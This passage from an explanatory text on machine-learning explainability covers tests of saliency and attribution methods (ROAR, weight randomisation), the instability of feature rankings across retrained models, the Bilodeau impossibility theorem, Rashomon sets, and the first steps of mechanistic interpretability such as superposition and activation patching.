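4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the ranking.

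They did this for shares from 10 to 90 per cent on three large sets of photographs, training five networks each time. Gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop (a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network) did no better than a random ranking, and often worse. An edge filter that ignores the model did at least as well as these three methods. Ordinary SmoothGrad was no improvement, but two variants did far better than random. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

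This result is weaker evidence against gradients than it looks, because ROAR measures the accuracy of a new network. It therefore partly tests which pixels carry information in the data, rather than which ones the original network used. As with the near-copies in the previous section, a retrained model can make up for a missing input by using others. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy might not fall until the last of a group of redundant inputs has been removed, which is one reason they test removing several different shares of the pixels.

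Song, Cha and Seo (2023) give a counterexample to ROAR in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. A label equals the first of two independent coin flips. One model relies on the first flip, and another, useless model relies on the second. A faithful method ranks highest the flip that each model uses, so it gets a bad ROAR score for the second model. A method that always ranks the first flip highest, regardless of the model, gets a perfect score for both.

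With photographs, the shape of the removed area also matters. Song and colleagues removed pixels from pictures of birds without using any model to choose them. They removed either pixels scattered at random or one random rectangle, and then retrained the network.

| Share of pixels removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
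| 90% | 62% | 5% |

Neither ranking contains any information about a model, yet the rectangle gets a much better score. Blurring a saliency map also makes the removed area more compact. It can't add information about the model, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later version designed to remove some of ROAR's biases. Compactness may partly explain why the two SmoothGrad variants did well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed more scattered pixels.

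### Randomising the weights

A more basic test is whether a saliency map depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

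The maps from Guided Backprop barely changed, even when all the weights were random. Gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird was still visible in their maps after many layers were randomized, but the rank correlation of the signed attributions fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the input image remains visible in the maps. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces similar images. People therefore can't judge whether a map is faithful to the model by how sensible it looks.

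A pass is easy to overinterpret. A map of pure noise changes completely every time it is computed, and Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that such noise scores very well on the similarity measure commonly used for this test. This favors noisy methods, including gradients.

A faithful method can also fail the randomisation test. If the lower layers of a network do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no change to the upper layers can make the output depend on it. A faithful map should then leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Some networks also have connections that bypass each layer, so randomising one layer may hardly affect the output. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of images with blurred patches, Guided Backprop did substantially better than gradients and integrated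 gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test. Covering parts of an image has the same problems as the deletion test, so this result doesn't establish that Guided Backprop is faithful. The randomisation test is best used to find methods that ignore the model, and a method that fails needs a closer look before it is discarded.

### Models with a known answer

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used tasks with a known answer. Each image contained two objects, and only one determined the label. For example, one network learned to identify a shape and another to identify a digit. Gradients and Guided Backprop both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps for the trained networks looked different from those for a random network. Guided Backprop therefore passed a version of the test it had failed on ordinary images.

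Data for which the correct ranking is known can also expose a bad test. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 inputs, only 4 of which carried information about the label, and removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Accuracy fell quickly if they didn't retrain the model, which made the worst ranking look like a good one. When they did retrain it, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed all 12 useless inputs.

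LIME did well on the test of this kind that used simple review classifiers, but success on a simple model may not carry over to a large network. Researchers who generate the data know how the labels arose, but not necessarily what the trained model learned. Even with a complete formula, researchers can define importance differently, which is why the two teams that used the ten-input simulation disagreed about where x1 should rank.

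### Rankings that change between runs

Sampling error can also make a ranking wrong, because LIME and most SHAP software rely on random samples. Patel found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats than KernelSHAP. Suppose the true attributions of income and job tenure are 0.30 and 0.28, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of about 0.028, and tenure will rank above income in about 24 per cent of runs.

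In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) show how to certify the top of a ranking at a chosen error rate, α. When the nearest competitor is the hardest to rule out, their test for input i against input j reduces to

(φᵢ − φⱼ) / √(σᵢ²/nᵢ + σⱼ²/nⱼ) > z

Here φ is an input's estimated attribution, σ² is the variance of a single sample and n is the number of samples. For α = 0.05, z is 1.96. In the example, the left side would typically be about 0.02 / 0.028 = 0.7, so the order is uncertain. Reaching 1.96 would take nearly eight times as many samples, and halving the gap between the attributions would quadruple the number of samples needed.

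To certify an order, the procedure first tests whether the top input's true importance is greater than that of every other input. If it passes, the procedure tests the second input against all those below it, and so on until a test fails. If k inputs pass, the probability that the top k ranks contain any error is at most α. A separate procedure certifies which inputs belong in the top k, for a k chosen in advance, but not their order. Both procedures allow for the possibility that the input with the highest estimate leads partly by chance. They assume that the estimates are independent, unbiased and normally distributed, with known variances, which is only approximately true in practice.

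Goldwasser and Hooker tested the procedure on neural networks for five datasets, with 30 cases from each and 50 runs per case. The error rate never exceeded α. But on the German credit data with α = 0.05, the procedure failed to certify even the top input for more than a quarter of the applicants. The median number of certified ranks was one, rising to two when α was 0.2. Many lists of an applicant's "top five reasons" may therefore contain inputs whose order would change if the lender ran the software again.

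If an analyst keeps sampling until a certain number of ranks pass the test, the error rate rises, because every extra test is another chance to pass by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. One uses a stricter test that remains valid however often the analyst checks. The other, StableSHAP, discards the samples for any two inputs that it can't separate and draws a new, larger set for them. This concentrates the computation on inputs that are hard to separate. For one person in US census data, marital status ranked first so clearly that StableSHAP needed only its initial 100 samples for that input. The stricter test was less efficient, and with α = 0.1 it failed to certify the order of the top five on all five datasets.

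If two inputs have exactly equal attributions, as in the saturated example, more sampling cannot establish an order, and the analyst should report a tie. Certification also covers only sampling error. In the example from Létoffé and colleagues, the input that determines the output has an exact SHAP value of 0, so more samples would only make the analyst more certain of a misleading ranking.

### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

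Many people take a positive attribution to mean that increasing the input would raise the model's output, and an attribution of zero to mean that changing the input would have no effect. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot support these conclusions in general.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is both additive (the paper's term is "complete") and linear. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

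Suppose that an analyst wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one input increases within a certain distance of the case. The analyst sees only the attributions, φ, and follows some rule h, where h(φ) is the probability of answering "falls". The rule has to work for every model in the class:

- **Specificity (Spec)** is the lowest probability of answering "rises" for any model whose output rises.
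- **Sensitivity (Sens)** is the lowest probability of answering "falls" for any model whose output falls.

The theorem states that, for every rule,

Spec ≤ 1 − Sens

No rule based on the attributions can guarantee better results than a coin flip, which already reaches this limit with a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5. The same holds for any other pair of local behaviours, such as an output that changes and one that stays flat.

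The proof constructs two models with the same attributions and opposite local behaviour. Consider an applicant with an income of €30,000, a baseline income of €20,000, and three models that ignore every other input:

| Model | Score at €20,000 | Score at €28,000 | Score at €30,000 | Score at €32,000 | Attribution of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 48 | 50 | 52 | +10 |
| B | 40 | 52 | 50 | 48 | +10 |
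| C | 60 | 48 | 50 | 52 | −10 |

The scores follow straight lines between these points. Only income affects the score, so an additive and linear method must attribute to income the whole difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score. Income's attribution is 10 in both model A and model B, although between €28,000 and €32,000 the score rises with income in A and falls in B. Models A and C behave identically in that range, but their income attributions have opposite signs.

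The inequality follows from A and B because the rule receives the same φ for both, so it outputs "falls" with the same probability, h(φ). The specificity is therefore at most 1 − h(φ) and the sensitivity is at most h(φ), so their sum can't exceed 1.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary around the case, and the baseline must include values outside that neighbourhood, such as €20,000 here. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to contain functions that follow either behaviour near the case and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition. The attributions for linear models, which don't meet it, do reveal how the output responds.

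This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues first address this question with a very simple class of models, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, with certain baselines, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs with a probability between 25 and 50 per cent.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 cases per dataset, they used each method to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each case, varied the input by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction, and ran the network on the copies. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments.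 Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

The earlier defence of SHAP, that it measures something different, also applies here, because the theorem does not show that SHAP values are wrong as contributions. But people use them to infer how a model responds to changes in its inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that eligibility criteria had no effect on the estimated benefit of treatment. Gradients do show how a model responds to small enough changes, but they can fail for larger ones.

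### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. If the applicant in the table wants to know whether another €2,000 of income would help, the lender can enter €32,000, run the model once and look at the score. Model A gives 52 and model B gives 48, a difference the lender could not have learned from the attribution of +10.

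Showing that an input has no effect anywhere in a range takes more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues propose testing n random values in the range and concluding that the input matters if any of them changes the output. This never raises a false alarm. Its probability of detecting a real effect is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the width of the range, ε is the smallest change in the output that counts, and L is the most that the output can change per unit of input. The limit L is necessary because otherwise the output could have a spike so narrow that random values would almost always miss it. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect an effect with a probability of at least 92 per cent.

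The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, with the same limits, a test on ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray needs about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90 per cent. That is practical for many models, but the same guarantee for every pixel of an image would take too many runs. The analyst also has to choose realistic changes, since an application with a higher income and an unchanged debt ratio may not match any real applicant. Few applicants can run a lender's model themselves, so the lender or an auditor would have to do it for them.

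## Equally accurate models that rank the inputs differently

The tests in the previous section check a ranking against one trained model. But lenders and hospitals retrain their models when new data arrive or someone changes a setting. The new model can be as accurate as the old one and still rely on different inputs, so a ranking that was faithful to the old model may be wrong for the new one. The ranking may also be a poor guide to the data, since another analyst could have trained a different model on the same records and published a different ranking.

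### The Rashomon effect

Breiman (2001), in the essay *Statistical Modeling*, named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people give very different accounts of the same incident. His simplest example is a linear regression that may use only 5 of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations usually have errors within 1 per cent of the lowest. He imagines three such equations, which use these variables:

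- 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27
- 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22
- 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28

Only variable 8 appears in two equations, with a coefficient of −0.6 in the first and −13.2 in the third. An analyst who fitted the first equation would report that variable 12 matters, while one who fitted the second would drop it.

Breiman saw the same effect in other kinds of model. When he removed a random 2 or 3 per cent of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on data with three inputs, changing only the random starting weights. He found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error, each giving a different picture of the data.

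The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. A large Rashomon set is a problem for a scientist who wants to learn which variables predict a disease, and for a lender who expects this year's ranking to hold after next year's retraining. A refused applicant who wants to know why a particular model refused them can still rely on a faithful ranking of that model's inputs.

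### Why no ranking can suit every model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this problem into a theorem about global rankings. They consider three properties:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives income a larger attribution than debt ratio, the ranking puts income higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
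- **Total:** the ranking orders every pair of inputs and has no ties. (They call this "complete", the word that Bilodeau and colleagues use for additive attributions.)

Suppose a lender's training procedure can produce two models that are about equally accurate. Model A gives income an attribution of 0.30 and debt ratio 0.25, and model B gives them the reverse. The proof is short:

1. A total ranking has to put one of the two inputs higher. Suppose it is income.
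2. A stable ranking is the same for both models, so income is also higher in the ranking for model B.
3. A ranking that is faithful to model B puts debt ratio higher, which contradicts step 2.
4. If the ranking puts debt ratio higher in step 1, it contradicts model A in the same way.

The lender can keep any two of the properties. It can publish a separate ranking for each model, declare a tie, or use one ranking for every model and accept that it will be wrong for some of them.

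Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof by computer, in the language Lean. The logic is simple, so the important question is whether models like A and B exist. They do if the two inputs are interchangeable, meaning that swapping their columns would leave the distribution of the data unchanged. Swapping the inputs' roles inside any model that gives them unequal attributions then produces another model with the same expected error and the opposite order. If the training procedure also treats the inputs alike, each order should come up in half of all retrainings.

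Real inputs are rarely interchangeable. If one of them matters more on average, the less common order comes up in fewer than half of the retrained models. Caraker and colleagues call the share of models with that order the flip rate, and approximate it by

flip rate ≈ Φ(−Δ/σ)

Here Δ is the average gap between the two attributions over many retrained models, σ is the standard deviation of the gap across those models, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If Δ is 0.02 and σ is 0.04, the flip rate is Φ(−0.5), or 31 per cent.

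Correlation alone is therefore not enough to make a ranking unstable, and the paper's main claim, that no ranking can have all three properties when inputs are correlated, is too broad. Its own experiments show this. In a well-known set of breast cancer data, two measurements of cell size with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48 per cent. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, had a flip rate of 2 per cent. In data on 32,581 Lending Club loans, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable. In one of these pairs, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much.

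How unevenly a model credits two correlated inputs also depends on the type of model. Gradient boosting trains each tree on the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree uses one of the two inputs, it captures most of the information they share, so the other input is less useful to later trees. Caraker and colleagues derive that the first input's attribution should be 1/(1 − ρ²) times the second's, where ρ is their correlation. For a correlation of 0.9 this is 5.3, but in simulations the trees used the first input only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often, so the formula doesn't predict the size of the effect well. The lasso can keep one of the inputs and drop the other entirely. In a random forest, the trees don't depend on each other, so the imbalance shrinks as the forest grows.

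### How common the problem is

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted models, with different random seeds, on each of 77 public datasets. They ranked each model's inputs by average absolute SHAP value on a fixed sample of records. Among pairs of inputs with a correlation above 0.5, they called a pair unstable if more than 10 per cent of the models (at least 3 of the 20) ranked the two inputs in the opposite order to the rest. At least one pair was unstable in 52 datasets, or 68 per cent. The share was 35 per cent for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93 per cent for the others.

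A dataset counts if it has just one unstable pair of inputs, even if that pair is far down the ranking. In the German credit data, for example, Caraker and colleagues flagged one correlated pair, the applicant's job and whether they had a telephone. The status of the applicant's bank account came first in the averaged ranking, with about twice the attribution of the next input.

They describe 68 per cent as a lower bound, because a test with 20 models will often miss a pair whose flip rate is just over 10 per cent. But the test can also wrongly count a pair as unstable. They calculate that a pair with a true flip rate of 5 per cent has a 7.5 per cent chance of looking unstable. If the pairs varied independently, a dataset with 50 such pairs would almost certainly have at least one that looked unstable. This may partly explain why nearly all the datasets with many inputs failed.

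In a separate experiment on the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models and split the patients into new training and test sets each time. Of the 435 pairs of inputs, 162 (37 per cent) were unstable. The researchers acknowledge a confound, since the SHAP values came from different patients as well as different models. The figure therefore overstates how much the models differ. When they kept the same training and test patients for every model and changed only the seed, 102 pairs (23 per cent) were unstable. This lower figure may understate the instability in practice, because a lender that retrains usually has new records as well as a new seed.

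Sampling error in the explanations accounts for little of the instability. Across 20 neural networks trained on the breast cancer data, 87 per cent of pairs of inputs were unstable. When Caraker and colleagues ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one network, with different background records, only 11 per cent were. Goldwasser and Hooker certify the order of the inputs in a single model by drawing more samples, but more samples can't make two different models rank the inputs the same way.

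### Averaging over 25 models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose, DASH, gives up on ordering every pair. The analyst trains about 25 models with different seeds, calculates the attributions for each and averages them. Two inputs count as tied if

|average gap| / (s/√M) < 1.96

where M is the number of models and s is the standard deviation of the gap across them. Averaging reduces the noise by a factor of √M. For the pair with an average gap of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.04, the flip rate falls from 31 per cent with single models to Φ(−2.5), or about 0.6 per cent, with averages of 25.

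In one simulation the flip rate for correlated inputs fell below 1 per cent with 25 models, and in another it fell from 16–19 per cent to 3–4 per cent. For the breast cancer pair with a correlation of 0.98, it was still 30 per cent. Caraker and colleagues report no flips for that pair with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so they presumably had just one average to look at. Their formula for the number of models needed to reduce the flip rate to 5 per cent, 2.71 × σ²/Δ², gives about 120 for this pair.

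Ranking inputs across several trained models requires extra training and can leave some inputs tied. A tie may mean that the order of those inputs would change with the next random seed, or only that the analyst has trained too few models to detect a small difference.

DASH also changes what the ranking describes, because it averages over 25 models, while the lender still uses only one of them to make decisions and the other 24 only for the explanation. In a simulation of loan refusals with five correlated kinds of income, 43 per cent of refused applicants had a different top-ranked input depending on which of 25 models was used. Averaging gives each of these applicants a stable top-ranked input, but it may not be the right one for the model that refused them.

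### Freight shipments and football matches

Averaging over seeds covers only one type of model. Balfaqih and Arief (2026) compared six types in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*. They used data on 5,964 shipments of HIV medicines, test kits and other health goods from an American aid programme. Each model predicts whether a shipment went by air, or by truck or ship. About 76 per cent went by air, so a program that always answered "air" would be right that often.

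The models have 47 inputs. Four are numbers (quantity, total value, unit price and weight), 38 indicate the destination country and 5 indicate the type of product. Balfaqih and Arief left out freight cost and pack price because these came too close to revealing the answer. They split the data at random 100 times, each time training every model on 80 per cent of it and testing on the other 20 per cent.

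| Model | Average accuracy | Inputs with much of the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, 2 neurons | 83.3% | Destination and product type |
| Logistic regression | 84.3% | Destination and product type |
| Neural network, 8 neurons | 84.4% | Destination and product type |
| Neural network, 3 layers of 64 neurons | 85.0% | Quantity, price, weight and value |
| Gradient boosting | 86.7% | Quantity, price, weight and value |
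| Random forest | 86.8% | Quantity, price, weight and value |

For 20 of the splits, they ran KernelSHAP on 100 test shipments per model and ranked the inputs by average absolute SHAP value. They measured the overlap between two top-five lists by dividing the number of inputs in both lists by the number in at least one. Two lists that share three inputs have an overlap of 3/7, or 0.43.

The average overlap between retrainings of the same model was 0.80 for gradient boosting, 0.76 for the random forest and only 0.38 for one of the neural networks. The average overlap between different models was 0.44, with individual pairs ranging from 0.11 (one input in common) to 1. Balfaqih and Arief had averaged the rankings over the 20 retrainings before comparing different models, so the different types of model still disagreed after averaging over seeds.

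Correlations over the full rankings hide this disagreement. They ranged from 0.83 to 0.98 between models, mainly because most of the 47 inputs had little importance in every model. Full-ranking correlations also differed from top-five stability when the models were retrained. Logistic regression had the most stable full ranking, with an average correlation of 0.92. The two tree-based models averaged between 0.76 and 0.79 despite their stable top fives, because the order of their many unimportant inputs was mostly noise.

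Balfaqih and Arief then ran a deletion test to check whether the rankings were faithful. Replacing the top five inputs with their averages changed the predicted probability of air freight by 18.3 percentage points for SHAP's ranking and 16.3 for LIME's, compared with 4.7 for five random inputs. Replacing SHAP's top five reversed 22.5 per cent of the predictions, compared with 5.2 per cent for random inputs. Because a yes-or-no input such as the destination can't take an average value, they repeated the test with values drawn from real shipments. The changes were 19.3 points for SHAP, 17.9 for LIME and 5.9 for random inputs. These results show that both methods find inputs that the models use, which suggests that much of the disagreement reflects real differences between the models. The test doesn't establish that the order within the top five is right.

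The study is weaker evidence for the Rashomon effect in the strict sense, because the models are not equally accurate. The random forest beat every linear and neural model by a margin too consistent to be chance, and the three models that relied most on quantity, price, weight and value were also the three most accurate. Each retraining used a new split of the data, so the retraining figures have the same confound as the breast cancer experiment. Balfaqih and Arief sensibly advise a logistics team in this position to act on the inputs that rank high in every model, such as quantity and whether the destination is Nigeria, and to treat the others as hypotheses. In all six models, the destination was also the main reason for the prediction about one shipment of test kits to Nigeria.

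Rankings can be much steadier than this. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) predicted the goal difference in about 5,400 matches from the top five European leagues. The 17 inputs were counts of events such as shots on target, passes and tackles. They trained each model with five random seeds and ranked the inputs by average absolute SHAP value. Across all 17 inputs, the average rank correlation between seeds was 0.990 for a random forest and 0.909 for a neural network. On the same kind of measure, the forest in the freight study scored 0.76 to 0.79, though with more inputs and new data each time.

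Tsai and colleagues also applied the trained models to 17 matches played by a Taiwanese university team. The forest's rankings remained stable, with a correlation of 0.988, but the neural network's correlation fell to 0.231, even though the same networks had produced largely similar rankings for professional matches. Rankings that are stable on familiar data may therefore be unstable on unfamiliar data, although 17 matches from one team is a very small sample.

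### The range of an input's importance

Instead of looking for one ranking, an analyst can report how much an input's importance varies across all the good models. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed a measure of this called model class reliance. They begin with one model f and a version of permutation importance that divides the two errors instead of subtracting them:

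MR(f) = error of f with the input shuffled / error of f

A value of 1 means that the model's accuracy does not depend on the input, and a value of 2 means that shuffling the input doubles the error. Model class reliance is the range of this ratio over the Rashomon set:

[min MR(f), max MR(f)], over all models f with error(f) ≤ error(reference model) + ε

The analyst chooses the class of models, the reference model and the margin ε.

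The earlier example, in which the outcome is x1 + x2 + x3 plus noise and x1 and x2 are near-copies, shows how to read the range. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1, like each input, and the analyst accepts any linear model with a mean squared error of up to 1.1. These three all qualify:

| Model | Error | Reliance on x1 | Reliance on x2 | Reliance on x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x1 + x3 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 1 | 2.8 |
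| x1 + x2 + x3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2x2 + x3 | 1.1 | 1 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

The range for x1 extends at least from 1 to 8.1, so one good model relies on it heavily and another does not use it. The same is true of x2. The range for x3 is much narrower and stays well above 1, even when the other qualifying linear models are included. An analyst with only the first model would rank x3 well below x1, but x3 is the only input that every good model relies on.

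Fisher and colleagues used this approach to study COMPAS, a commercial program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The company keeps its formula secret, but the scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, are public. Fisher and colleagues considered a flexible class of models that predict those scores and calculated how much the good ones could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. To reach this conclusion, they had to assume that at least one good model in the class relies on these inputs as much as COMPAS does, which nobody can check without seeing COMPAS. Even if the conclusion is correct, race or sex could still have an unacceptable influence on the scores.

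The minimum and maximum importance are practical to compute for linear models and some kernel models, but doing so for neural networks was an open problem when Fisher and colleagues wrote. The range can also be unstable. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) resampled a dataset of 124 records 500 times and found every good decision tree for each resample. The number of good trees varied from ten to more than ten thousand. For one input, importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, where 0 means no importance. The first range implies that a model can be good without relying on the input, while the second implies that every good model relies on it.

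Their solution is to combine the resamples into one distribution. The analyst draws many new datasets from the original by sampling records with replacement, finds the Rashomon set for each, and measures the input's importance in every model in the set. The Rashomon importance distribution is then

RID(k) = average over resamples of (number of good models with importance ≤ k / number of good models)

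If the importance is at most 0.1 in 2 of 10 good models for one resample and in 6,000 of 10,000 for another, the shares are 0.2 and 0.6, which average 0.4. Each resample has equal weight, however many good models it produces. The analyst can read the average importance and its uncertainty from the whole curve. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that estimates from a single model can change when the analyst replaces just one record.

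Donnelly and colleagues applied the method to human T cells and found that the gene LINC00486, which nobody had studied in connection with HIV, helped predict the amount of virus. The result is a lead for laboratory work and doesn't show that the gene affects the virus.

Linking the distribution to the process that generated the data requires assuming that models close to that process in error are also close to it in importance. When inputs are near-copies of each other, this holds only if the allowed difference in error is very small. In the table above, 2x1 + x3 has an error only 0.1 higher than the true formula, but its reliance on x1 is 8.1 instead of 3. The method also needs the full Rashomon set, and in 2023 published software could find it for only one kind of nonlinear model, decision trees. Analysts can retrain a neural network many times and compare the results, but they can't know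 which good models they have missed.

### The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a co-author of both methods, argued in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that people should avoid black boxes for important decisions. Her first argument is that a post-hoc explanation that matched the model on every case could replace the model. Any other explanation is wrong for some cases, and the person affected can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

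This argument works well against substitutes such as LIME's linear models, which are meant to behave like the original. It is less convincing against exact statements about a small part of the model's behaviour, such as a lender's finding that the score rises by 2 when it runs its model with a higher income.

Rudin's second argument is that interpretable models often lose little or no accuracy, at least for data in tables with meaningful inputs. Breiman had thought otherwise. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave random forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. His advice was to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand the model. He compared the two on ten datasets, including these five:

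| Dataset | Error of a single tree | Error of a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Glass types | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that the conflict between accuracy and simplicity is not a general rule. She argues from the Rashomon effect that if a great many models are about equally accurate, there is a good chance that some of them are simple. Breiman's comparison also used trees grown one split at a time, whereas modern algorithms can search for the best small tree as a whole.

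In recent studies, ordinary simple models are still less accurate than complex ones, but the gap varies. In the freight study, logistic regression was 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the random forest, or about 30 more errors in a test set of 1,193 shipments. In the football study, a single decision tree was off by an average of 1.77 goals, compared with 1.20 for the forest and 1.18 for the neural network. Neither study tested a tree that an algorithm had optimised as a whole, so these results don't refute Rudin. But even a large Rashomon set may not contain a simple model, so a developer has to look for one in each dataset. For photographs, even a short formula over the inputs would explain very little, because a single pixel means little to a person.

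People can read an interpretable model's calculation directly, so they don't need a separate explanation that might be unfaithful. They still have to decide whether "importance" means slope, contribution or something else, as with the lender's formula in the first section. The Rashomon effect also remains. Breiman's three regressions are all short enough to read, but they use almost entirely different variables. The lasso produces short formulas partly by dropping correlated inputs, and which one it keeps can depend on small chance differences in the data. A lender with several readable, equally accurate models can at least compare them and reject one that relies on an applicant's district if another doesn't.

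## Tracing the computation inside a neural network

Suppose one lender approves anyone who has a guarantor or collateral, and another approves only people who have both. For an applicant with both, compared with someone with neither, the guarantor and the collateral each have a Shapley value of 1/2 at either lender. A ranking shows how much each input counted, but not how the model combined them.

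Two models can give the same output for every possible input but compute it in different steps. For example, exclusive or (XOR) is a rule that outputs 1 if exactly one of two yes-or-no inputs is 1. One program could check that at least one input is 1, and then that they aren't both 1. Another could check whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true. Any ranking method that uses only inputs and outputs ranks the inputs the same way for both programs.

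Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine a neural network's internal values to look for the steps it takes to reach a prediction. Nobody can test a large network on every input, so knowing these steps could help predict what it will do with untested ones.

### Neurons that respond to several concepts

Most of this research concerns language models, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and process them in layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of neurons that processes the information at each token. A neuron's activation is its value on a particular input.

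The texts that activate a neuron often have nothing in common, so the obvious way to interpret a network, which is to look for what each neuron's texts share, often fails. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming code and proper names. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offers an explanation. A network can store more concepts than it has neurons if each concept is a pattern of activations across several neurons, and the patterns overlap. This is superposition. Suppose two neurons have to store three concepts, with these patterns:

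- city name: (1, 0)
- date: (−0.5, 0.87)
- code: (−0.5, −0.87)

If several concepts are present, their patterns add up. To read a concept back, a later layer multiplies each of the two activations by the corresponding number in that concept's pattern, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with 0.

| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | City reading | Date reading | Code reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
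| City | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Date | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Code | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| City and date | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme recovers a single concept perfectly, but it recovers two concepts together at half strength, and all three cancel out. It therefore works only if the concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once. This is plausible for language, since most concepts are absent from any given piece of text. The scheme also makes single neurons harder to interpret. Neuron 1 has the same activation for a date as for code, so distinguishing them requires reading both neurons together.

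Real networks partly fit this account. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic, as the theory predicts for very sparse concepts, while other networks have both clean and polysemantic neurons. The neat geometry of small examples is much less certain to carry over to large networks.

### Activation patching

Researchers can test whether an internal value matters without knowing what it represents. The standard method, activation patching, compares two runs. For example, a model should continue "The parents" with "are" in one run and "The parent" with "is" in the other.

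1. Run the model on "The parents" and record its score for "are" minus its score for "is".
2. Run it on "The parent" and save the internal values.
3. Run it on "The parents" again, but replace one internal value with the saved one and let everything after it compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the score difference has moved.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the effect as

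effect = M(original run) − M(original run with the value replaced)

where M is the measured output, here the score difference. Suppose M is 3 for "The parents" and −2 for "The parent", and copying one neuron's activation across lowers it from 3 to 1. The effect is 2, or 40 per cent of the gap of 5 between the two runs.

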